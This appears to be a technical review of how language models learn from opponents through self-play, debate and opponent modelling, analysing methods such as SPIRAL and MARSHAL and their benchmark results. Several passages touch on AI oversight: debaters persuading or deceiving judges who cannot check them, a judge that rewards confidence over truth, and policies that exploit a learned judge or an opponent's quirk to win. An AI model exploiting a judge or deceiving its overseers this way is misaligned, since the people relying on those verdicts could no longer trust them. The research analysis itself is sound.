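# Self-play and opponent modelling between language model agents: what learning from adversaries adds to reasoning, and its limits

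## Background: three ways to learn from an opponent

Self-play trains a program through games against copies of itself. It produced champion-level backgammon and Go programs, and in the past few years researchers have applied it to language models in the hope of improving their reasoning. In opponent modelling, an agent predicts what another agent will do and chooses its own move accordingly. Debate combines the two by having models argue over a question, and in some versions a judge picks the winner.

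A school problem can show how these differ. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave copies of a chatbot this puzzle: a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so how many gems are there? The answer is 595 (175 diamonds, 140 rubies, 280 emeralds). An easy mistake is to subtract 35 again when counting the emeralds, which gives 560. The puzzle would become a contest if copy A defended 595, copy B defended 560, each read what the other wrote, and one of them won at the end.

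A can use this for practice, and B's skill sets the difficulty. If B gives up at the first objection, A can win with a sloppy argument and has no pressure to improve, but if B defends 560 skilfully, A needs a careful count to win. In self-play, A and B are copies of one model, so any improvement in A also appears in B, and the difficulty rises with A's skill.

A can also learn to predict B. If B has subtracted twice in earlier puzzles, A can expect the same slip and go straight to the emeralds. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, its goals or its general type of behaviour. The idea goes back at least to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player uses the other's past moves as a forecast. A can form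 its prediction within a single conversation, without any change to its weights.

Finally, A can learn from the content of B's text, which may include a step worth copying or a criticism that A has to answer. In the transcript that Du and colleagues print, one copy started with an answer of 225, moved to 560 after reading the other's correct solution, and reached the correct answer, 595, only a round later. The correction came from the text it read, and the same text in a textbook might have helped just as much. So a model can gain from an opponent's arguments even when competing with that opponent adds nothing. Most experiments mix practice, prediction and borrowed content, and much of the disagreement about them is over which one produced the gains.

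### Policies, rewards and equilibria

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move or utterance. A language model's policy is the network with its current weights, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text. A and B have the same weights and are on different sides only because their instructions differ.

A reward is a number that scores the result, say +1 for winning the argument about the gems and −1 for losing it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. The reward usually comes at the end, so if A wins after six statements, the training procedure has the difficult task of determining which of them helped.

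The contest over the gems is a zero-sum game, because when A scores +1, B scores −1. If both copies instead earned a point whenever they agreed on 595, they would be partners. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model on both sides of zero-sum games. The next section describes the method in more detail.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one given opponent. Suppose B concedes whenever the other side announces that it has checked the sum twice. A's best response is then to announce this every time, and A doesn't need to count any gems. This policy wins every game against B but is useless against opponents without this quirk. B is highly exploitable, meaning that it loses badly to an opponent trained to beat it.

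A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Which pairs are equilibria depends on who decides the winner. If the copies choose which answer to defend and a program that knows the total decides, both defending 595 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to 560. If the learners and training method stay the same but the judge cannot count and favours the more confident speaker, both copies do best by sounding as sure as they can, regardless of the number of gems.

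Playing for the worst case can also mean scoring lower against imperfect opponents. Albrecht and Stone describe how chess programs traditionally chose moves by assuming a perfect opponent, and how researchers then noticed that real players have biases and limited calculation. A program that accounts for those limits can score better than one that assumes perfect play, but it risks losing that advantage if its predictions are wrong.

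### Learning without an opponent

Learning from an opponent matters little if a model learns just as well alone, so two single-agent methods serve as the comparison. Both can be applied to the treasure chest example.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation. The trainer shows it a worked solution ending in 595 and adjusts its weights to make it more likely to write that solution, word by word. This works quickly where good examples exist, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data is often expensive or unreliable, and may limit how well the learner can perform.

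In training on verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions without being shown a worked example, and a program compares the final number with the correct answer, 595. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that after a model's initial training on text, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgment using a program such as a unit test. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that leaving out the learned judge removes a component the model could otherwise learn to exploit, and gives DeepSeek-R1 as the example of a model that developed long reasoning and self-checking this way. However, the program reports only whether the whole attempt succeeded, so a solution that reaches 595 through two mistakes that cancel out receives the full reward.

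Verifiable rewards also require problems with known answers, which people usually have to write. Liu and colleagues make this their main argument for games, since a game generates its own positions and results. That is a reason to want self-play to work, but evidence that it does must show a gain over imitation and verifiable rewards, not only over the model before extra training.

There is a theoretical reason to expect something more from an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare the methods by what they demand of a judge with limited time. Write *H* for the judge's verdict and *q* for the question:

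- Imitation corresponds to *H(q)*. The judge can work out the answer unaided.
- Single-agent reinforcement learning corresponds to ∃*x* *H(q, x)*. There is some solution *x* that the judge can check once it is on the table.
- A two-move game corresponds to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*. There is a solution *x* that the judge still accepts after hearing any objection *y*.

Each further exchange adds another quantifier. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets a fast judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For a single-agent learner, the class is NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The results assume perfect play and a judge that never errs on the last small step, but trained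 models don't play perfectly and real judges can get that step wrong.

### Two procedures called debate

The literature uses the word "debate" for two quite different things.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no judge, winner or training. Using three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on six-number arithmetic expressions from 67% for a single copy to 82%, and on grade-school word problems from 77% to 85%. They also found cases where every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one.

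Those comparisons look weaker now that later researchers have given voting as much computation as debate. Du and colleagues included a majority vote among copies, which scored 69% and 81%, but acknowledged that debate used more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, comparing debate among three copies over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Averaged over four tasks, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%, while debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as voting. The debating copies corrected errors more often than they introduced them, nearly always in the first exchange, but this gave debate no advantage over voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) also credits voting with most of the benefit. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a vote alone raised average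 accuracy over seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) mentions a workshop study in which debate was 1.3 points ahead at equal compute, though the difference fell within that study's uncertainty. On balance, multi-agent debate looks mostly like a computationally intensive way to pool several attempts, and its early gains are weak evidence that models learn from opposition.

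Irving and colleagues proposed adversarial debate, a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the fact that hurts the other side most, and the exchange stops at a point the judge can settle. The agents train on this game through self-play, and afterwards they can answer questions directly, without a debate.

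This approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In their small test, two players saw a handwritten digit and a judge network did not. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the players chose them and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. The players were not trained, and picked pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge. Successful lies clustered on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. If an honest player had been allowed to show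 a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, it could have proved that the digit was not an 8.

### From backgammon to open argument

Self-play had its first major success in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. With hand-designed features added, it played better than every previous program, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Experts changed their opening play after studying its analysis.

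AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, did the same for Go without human games or hand-designed features. It played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. That is strong evidence for self-play over imitation, though the opponent was only part of what taught AlphaGo Zero. At every move it also ran a lookahead search that usually found better moves than the network alone, and the network learned from those.

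Board games suit this kind of training unusually well. The rules define exactly which moves are legal, when the game ends and who wins, and a computer can simulate as many games as the available computing power allows. Irving and colleagues describe Go as a debate with the rules as judge, because a novice who can't assess a master's move can still count the score at the end. But Tesauro warned that a program playing only itself may explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice helped by forcing the program into more varied positions.

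Open argument has no built-in score to show who won. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, observe that games such as negotiation and bargaining need human judgments or a learned reward model to determine the outcome, which makes large-scale self-play difficult. They chose a word game instead, in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word and a simple text search determines the winner. Most self-play work with language models likewise stays in mathematics and code, where automatic checkers supply reliable rewards, according to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026). *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few of the questions people care about take the form of a two-player zero-sum game.

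Researchers can therefore train a model on games with a clear winner and hope that the skill is useful elsewhere, or train it on argument itself and rely on a judge. Training on games raises three questions. Does playing against copies of itself improve a model's reasoning more than imitation or verifiable rewards would? Does the improvement carry over from, say, a card game to a mathematics exam? And does a policy that beats its own copies also play well against an opponent it has not trained against?

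Training models to argue raises a fourth question, whether winning means arguing better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) measures how often a debater wins separately from how often the judge is right, because the first can rise without the second. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether people can judge a debate accurately at all when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

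## How a language model is trained by playing against itself

Self-play with language models follows the same loop as in backgammon, except that a language model writes out its reasoning before each move, and training changes both the reasoning and the move. This is why game results can affect how a model reasons about a mathematics problem, and it is also how the training can go wrong.

### Adversarial Taboo and learning from winners

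Cheng and colleagues chose Adversarial Taboo, a game in which only the attacker knows the secret word. The attacker tries to trick the defender into saying the word, but may not say it itself. The defender can announce one guess, and wins if the guess is right or loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after five turns, the game is a draw.

In one game the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender lost by answering correctly. In another, the word was "panda". The attacker mentioned China, black and white colouring and bamboo, and the defender guessed the word. A good attacker has to steer the conversation towards the word without making it obvious.

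Cheng and colleagues used two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Neither followed the rules reliably, so they first trained both to imitate GPT-4, which had played one game against itself for each of 30,000 words. In each of the three rounds of self-play that followed, a frozen copy of the model played both roles on a list of 50,000 common words, and the model then trained on the stored games. This method, called offline training, is efficient because generating conversations is slow and the trainer can do it all at once. However, by the end of a round the model is learning from games that an older version of itself played.

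Cheng and colleagues spread the winner's reward over its turns, counting each turn 0.8 times as much as the next because later turns have more to do with the final slip or guess. They also assumed that two copies of one model are evenly matched, so the expected result is zero for both roles. A turn's advantage is therefore its share of the reward, with nothing subtracted.

Training with negative advantages, which makes the loser's text less likely, was unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. So they trained only on the winner's turns and mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' other skills. This worked, but it discards the loser's half of each game, so an attacker that gives the word away learns nothing directly from that mistake.

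### One training step in SPIRAL

SPIRAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains online. The current model plays a batch of games, the trainer updates its weights on those games straight away, and the updated model plays the next batch. The model doesn't imitate a stronger one at any stage, and it trains on the losing side's turns as well as the winner's. SPIRAL also uses three games instead of one: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck), and a negotiation in which players trade resources that they value differently.

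A single training step goes like this:

1. The program samples a game, say Kuhn poker. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 0 has the jack, the lowest card, and player 1 has the king, the highest.
2. The model receives a description of the game and an instruction to act as player 0. It writes out some reasoning and ends with a move. Here it bets, as a bluff.
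3. The program extracts the move and prompts the same model as player 1, showing it the king and the bet but not the jack. The model reasons again and calls.
4. The game ends and the program scores it. Player 1 gets +1 and player 0 gets −1. A draw would give both players 0, and no move earns anything before the end.
5. Once the batch is full, the trainer updates the weights on everything the model wrote in both roles, including the reasoning.

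Liu and colleagues repeat this for 400 steps of 128 samples each, which takes about 25 hours on eight H100 processors for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The update in step 5 follows a policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the weights:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E [ Σₚ Σₜ *A*ₚ(*τ*) · ∇ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *p*, *G*) ]

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, *J* for the expected return that training tries to increase, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights.
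- E is an average over the sampled games *G* and over the complete playthroughs *τ* of each game.
- *p* is the role, 0 or 1, and *t* runs over the turns that this role played.
- *s*ₜ is the state of the game as the model saw it at turn *t*, and *y*ₜ is the text it wrote in reply.
- *π*(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *p*, *G*) is the probability that the policy gives to that text. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.
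- *A*ₚ(*τ*) is the advantage of role *p*. If it is positive, the update makes the text more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

*J* cannot be maximised as a plain sum of the two roles' returns, because that sum is zero whatever the weights are. The usual solution, given in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of SPIRAL, is to treat each role in turn as the learner, hold the other role's moves fixed as if they were part of the environment, and add the two gradients.

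All of a role's turns in one game get the same advantage. Player 0's bluff gets a negative advantage here because the opponent happened to hold the king, although the same bluff might have made an opponent with a queen fold. Such accidents average out only over many games.

### Why each role needs its own baseline

If the trainer used the raw result as the advantage, every game would make the winner's half of the transcript more likely and the loser's half less likely, with equal weight. Both halves come from the same weights and have a lot in common, since each role restates the rules, lists its options and compares outcomes. Making the loser's reasoning less likely can therefore also make the winner's less likely. The opponent also changes during training, so a bluff that wins now may lose a few updates later.

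*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the game-playing part of the gradient can be exactly zero in an extreme case, where a single response proposes a strategy for each player. If the trainer scores that response as *r* for one player and −*r* for the other, and standardises all the scores together, the two contributions cancel. In SPIRAL, the two roles write separate texts, so their opposing contributions don't cancel exactly, but they can still make the update very noisy.

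The standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the role's expected return. Li and colleagues explain that a baseline that doesn't depend on the moves leaves the gradient correct on average and changes only its variance, which is lowest when the baseline is close to the true expected return. A single shared baseline therefore makes the gradients noisier, not biased, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which presents a later self-play method that also uses role-specific baselines, describes them as biased.

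In a zero-sum game, the two players' returns always cancel, so a baseline averaged over both roles is always zero, the value Cheng and colleagues assumed, and does not help. SPIRAL instead keeps a separate running average of returns for each combination of game and role, which Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE).

Suppose the first mover's average return in some game is +0.3. The second mover's is then −0.3, and the advantages are:

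| Result | First mover's advantage | Second mover's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 |
| Second mover wins | −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |

An upset therefore changes the weights almost twice as strongly as the expected result. If there are no draws, the first mover wins 65% of the time, and 0.65 × 0.7 equals 0.35 × 1.3, so the advantages average zero in both roles. Without the baseline, training would weight the first mover's text by +0.3 on average and the second mover's by −0.3, just because of who moved first.

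The baseline also has to change as the model trains. After each game, SPIRAL sets it to 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the new result. Liu and colleagues found that the first mover won 42.7% of self-play games before training and 62.4% after 400 steps. The first mover's expected return therefore rose from about −0.15 to +0.25, so a baseline fixed at the start would have ended up with the wrong sign.

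SPIRAL updates the baseline before subtracting it, so each result slightly shifts the baseline it is compared with. This multiplies every advantage by 0.95, so the 0.7 and 1.3 in the example become 0.665 and 1.235. The order is harmless, though it looks like a mistake, because shrinking every advantage by the same factor leaves the direction of the update unchanged.

### When the model stops reasoning

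To test how much the baselines matter, Liu and colleagues trained the same model without them. Its reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and eventually it wrote little more than the word "bet". They call this thinking collapse. With the baselines, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

The damage extended to mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, about when the reasoning disappeared. On general reasoning questions, the model without baselines dropped from 44% to 40%, while the one with them rose from 40% to 47%. The paper places the collapse within 100 updates in one passage but after 200 in another.

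The reward does not require the model to reason. In Kuhn poker, the reply "bet" with no reasoning is a legal move and can win. Once the model gives nearly all its probability to that reply, it rarely tries anything else, and the gradient for that reply is close to zero. Consistent with this explanation, the size of the gradient without baselines jumped erratically and then fell to nearly zero after step 200, whereas with baselines it stayed at about 0.1.

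The reason the baselines make such a large difference is less clear. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the variance of the gradient, but in the example above, subtracting 0.3 lowers the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.91. The reduction would be much larger in a game that one role nearly always wins, and early training may include such games. The ablation (a test that removes one component of a method) shows that the baselines prevented the collapse in this setup, but not that uneven roles caused it.

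### MARSHAL: credit for each turn

SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same credit, which is a poor fit for games where players score along the way. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi players can see each other's cards but not their own, so they give each other hints. Both get a point whenever either plays a card in the right order. A hint scores no points, but it can make the next two points possible.

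MARSHAL builds on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Yuan and colleagues change what goes into the comparison. For each turn, they first add up all the rewards from that turn to the end of the game:

*R*ₖ = *r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + (reward at the last turn)

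A turn's advantage is the sum of the points that follow it minus the average of these sums for the same role. If two points follow a hint and the average is 1.5, the hint has an advantage of 0.5. A turn taken after both points were scored gets no credit for them.

MARSHAL adds up the rewards before standardising them, so it subtracts the average only once. An earlier version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards standardises each reward first, which subtracts the average reward once for every turn still to come. A turn's advantage then depends on how long the game goes on as well as on how well the model plays. A rival method, MT-GRPO, compares the reward at each turn with rewards at the same turn in other games, but fewer games last until the later turns, which makes those averages less reliable. Yuan and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe with MARSHAL and MT-GRPO, and scored them on a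 scale where 0 is the worst observed result and 100 is the theoretical best. MARSHAL scored 53.7 on tic-tac-toe against 50.1 for MT-GRPO, and 50.5 against 36.7 on the small version of Hanabi, which neither model had practised.

The separate averages for each role serve the same purpose as RAE, but MARSHAL averages the current batch, while SPIRAL keeps a running average of past games.

For their ablation, Yuan and colleagues trained one model on each game and tested it on all three, plus three harder games it had not seen. They scored moving first and moving second separately in the competitive games, which gives ten scores per model. Removing a component lowered this many of them:

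| Model trained on | Scores that fell without credit per turn | Scores that fell without separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Small Hanabi | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Some of the drops are large. The Kuhn poker model's score when moving first in Leduc hold'em, a bigger poker game, fell from 63.9 to 35.7 without separate roles and to 32.3 without credit per turn. But removing credit per turn raised the same model's score when moving first in Kuhn poker from 79.0 to 92.5. The results are more mixed than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they conclude that both components are essential.

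The pattern for separate roles is more convincing. In Hanabi both players receive the same points, so their average returns are similar and it makes little difference whether the trainer averages them together or separately. Removing separate roles therefore lowered the Hanabi model's score on its own game only slightly, from 55.6 to 52.5, and most of its other scores rose. Role-specific baselines are useful when the roles have different expected returns, as the theory predicts, and there is little reason to use them otherwise.

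The benefit of assigning credit to each turn is harder to explain. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the reward for the result comes only at the end, so it adds the same amount to the credit for every turn a player takes. Credit differs between turns only because Yuan and colleagues add two extra rewards, one for a correctly formatted move and one that favours short responses. The method therefore cannot single out good moves in these games, and any gain must come from how it handles the extra rewards or from the different normalisation.

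Hanabi provides useful information for assigning credit to each turn, and a direct comparison with RAE gives a clearer result there. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on their three games using RAE, SPIRAL's estimator. It scored 24.9 on the small version of Hanabi, against 54.3 for MARSHAL. On Kuhn poker, which gives a single result at the end, RAE was slightly ahead, at 42.1 to 40.1.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward for short responses from tic-tac-toe training, they saw the opposite of thinking collapse. The average response grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens. The model then lost 20.4% of its games of small Hanabi by exceeding the length limit, up from 9.6%, and its Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 38.2. Rewarding only wins and losses does little to limit how much a model writes, so response length can drift in either direction.

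### Baselines for hundreds of games

A running-average baseline for each game and role is practical with three games, because each comes up many times in every batch. Li and colleagues have a language model write new games, and variations in rules, board size and notation bring the total to 336 versions. Most of these come up only a few times during training. With SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at zero moves only 23% of the way to the true value after five games. If the first mover's expected return is 0.3, the baseline has reached only 0.07, and the model may have changed by then.

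Their alternative, CRAB, shares information between games. The trainer plays each sampled game five times per batch. To set the baseline for one playthrough, it averages the same role's results in the other four and combines that average with a prediction. The prediction comes from a formula that uses the role and the game's rules and size, which the trainer fits to all earlier batches. The average and the prediction normally get equal weight, so if they are 0.5 and 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The average gets more weight when a batch contains more results for the game. Leaving out the playthrough itself keeps the baseline independent of the moves made in it.

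Li and colleagues compared the two estimators on the same games, starting from the same trained model. With RAE, scores peaked early, typically within 40 steps, and then were well below their starting level for most of the training. CRAB outperformed RAE on all four models tested, by 0.5 to 2.2 points averaged over 13 reasoning benchmarks. Unlike RAE, however, CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the current position is, so some of its lead may come from that rather than from sharing information between games.

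## Does skill learned in games carry over to other reasoning?

Li and colleagues compared their two estimators on reasoning tests because the aim is to improve reasoning rather than poker. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and logic usually rise after training on games, but it is much less clear how much of the rise comes from the games rather than from extra training of any kind.

### SPIRAL's results

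Liu and colleagues trained several open models on SPIRAL's three games, without any mathematics or science questions, and then gave them eight reasoning tests. Six are in mathematics, including MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school contest with 30 questions a year. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores over the eight tests, in per cent.

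| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 | 1.0 |

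The last row is the average of the eight individual scores. The paper reports averages of 74.1 and 75.9 for that model, which would make the gain 1.8 points.

Self-play beat imitation for every model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play averaged 44.5 ± 0.5 over three training runs with different random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. With twice as many games to imitate, the imitation model scored 39.7. The self-play model's win rate also fell less on larger versions of the three games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. It fell from 47.1% to 36.1%, while the imitation model's fell from 39.1% to 18.4%.

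The gains are smaller when a model already reasons well. The first three models in the table gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.4 points. Having less room to improve explains only part of the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started lower than Qwen3-4B-Base and gained only 2 points.

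Liu and colleagues chose the three games to teach complementary skills: spatial reasoning, probability and strategic planning. Training on all three raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 44.5, but training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, achieved about nine-tenths of that gain, with a score of 43.4. Such a large gain from one game is surprising if the model was learning distinct skills from each. Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the score to 41.3.

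### Results alone and in groups

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which is already a reasoning model. They tested it alone on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and then as a component of two multi-agent systems. One is an adversarial debate with a judge, and in the other, AutoGen, copies of the model cooperate through conversation. No model received further training on the benchmarks.

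| Model | Alone | In debate | In AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with MARSHAL on three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

MARSHAL added 3.5 points on average in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. It added only 2.1 when the model worked alone, less than SPIRAL did.

The single-agent gains are fragile. All of SPIRAL's average gain of 3.0 points comes from two of the seven tests. Its score rose from 39.8 to 51.2 on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 70 to 80 on AMC, a school mathematics contest. The changes on the other five tests add up to −0.3 points. MARSHAL's improvement also comes mostly from AQUA, where it gained 12.2 points.

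The untrained model's score of 39.8 on AQUA when working alone is suspicious, because the same model scored 80.7 in debate. On grade-school word problems, it scored about 95 in both settings. Debate is unlikely to double a model's ability at algebra. Yuan and colleagues used different evaluation programs for the two settings, and the single-agent program may have failed to recognise many correct answers. If so, game training may have helped mainly by changing how the model wrote its answers.

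Another problem with the group results is that some of the tests are small. The largest gain in AutoGen was 10 points on AIME, or three questions out of 30. AMC added 5 points, or two questions out of 40. Those five questions account for 15 of the 21 points that MARSHAL gained in total across the seven tests. In debate, the largest gain was 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or 15 more correct answers out of 198. If the two scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

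The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single score. Yuan and colleagues also trained a separate model on each game, and each had a higher average score than the untrained model in both systems. A larger, 8-billion-parameter version gained 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. A small but real gain therefore seems likely, although the tests share the same questions and AIME again contributes heavily.

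Yuan and colleagues also conclude that competitive games help in debate and cooperative games help in cooperation. The debate scores fit this conclusion. The models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker scored 75.0 and 74.5, while the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, scored 73.7. In AutoGen, however, the poker and Hanabi models tied at 81.5.

### The habits that might carry over

Liu and colleagues propose that poker improves mathematics because the model learns general habits of reasoning. In one of their examples, from Kuhn poker, the model holds the jack and the opponent bets. The model considers each choice in turn: folding loses one chip, and calling loses two because the jack cannot win, so it folds. In a mathematics problem, it applies the same method to an equation in two whole numbers, *m* and *n*. It tries each value of *n* from 0 to 5 and finds the right solutions. The printed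 solution doesn't rule out larger values of *n*, so it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

To measure such habits, they used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, and then to count them. Late in training, it found these frequencies:

| Habit | Share of poker games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72% | 71% |
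| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues describe the figures for case analysis as near-perfect transfer. But similar frequencies in games and mathematics don't show that one caused the other, because mathematics problems often call for cases anyway. A test for transfer would compare mathematics solutions before and after game training, and include a model that had improved by some other route. Their analysis follows only SPIRAL's own checkpoints. If a model trained on mathematics problems showed the same increase in case analysis, the increase wouldn't be specific to game training.

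The counts also depend heavily on the judgment of GPT-4.1, which named the patterns and classified the examples. In one prompt, Liu and colleagues asked it to explain why certain patterns transfer well, which presumes that they do. They spot-checked the labels by hand. Even if the labels are accurate, a solution with clearly marked cases can still contain poor reasoning. In an astronomy problem that required answers to the nearest power of ten, the model was dividing its work into numbered cases by step 128, but its answers were wrong. At step 400 it correctly rounded 13.8 billion years to 10 billion. Liu and colleagues marked that whole solution correct, although it also gave 20 minutes and 400,000 years as powers of ten, which they are not.

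Yuan and colleagues suggest that social habits carry over instead. In tic-tac-toe, their model identifies that it is moving second and should block. In debate, it identifies that it is on the opposing side and should look for an alternative answer. They also classified the debate system's failures on GPQA-Diamond. Failures of interaction, such as ignoring another copy's argument or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5%, while problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%. This could explain why MARSHAL did better than SPIRAL when models worked in groups but not when they worked alone.

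### STRATAGEM: rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

If general habits are what carry over, rewarding only the win is an indirect way to teach them. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe that a poker player can win, and earn the same +1 reward, either by relying on the rule that a king beats a queen, which is useless outside cards, or by listing the cases and comparing their expected payoffs, which is useful in many subjects. They add that a game's rules never change, whereas in a long mathematics problem each result can change what the solver should do next. A model trained on games may therefore get little practice at adapting its reasoning.

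Their method keeps SPIRAL's three games and its separate baselines for each role. It changes the advantage of each trajectory, meaning everything that one player saw and wrote during a game. GPT-4 reads a sample of the trajectories and gives each one two scores, and the trainer assigns the average scores to the rest. The new advantage is

*A* = *A*_game × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*

- *A*_game is SPIRAL's usual advantage.
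- *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning might transfer. It combines marks for abstract language (35%), clear structure (35%) and appeals to general principles (30%).
- *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how the reasoning develops during the game. It combines marks for building on earlier conclusions (40%), going deeper (35%) and adapting to the opponent (25%).

Suppose a player wins and *A*_game is 0.7. If its reasoning is fully abstract and develops well, the new advantage is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.9. If it repeats a card-specific rule and its reasoning gets worse from turn to turn, the advantage is 0.7 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and training makes that text less likely even though the player won.

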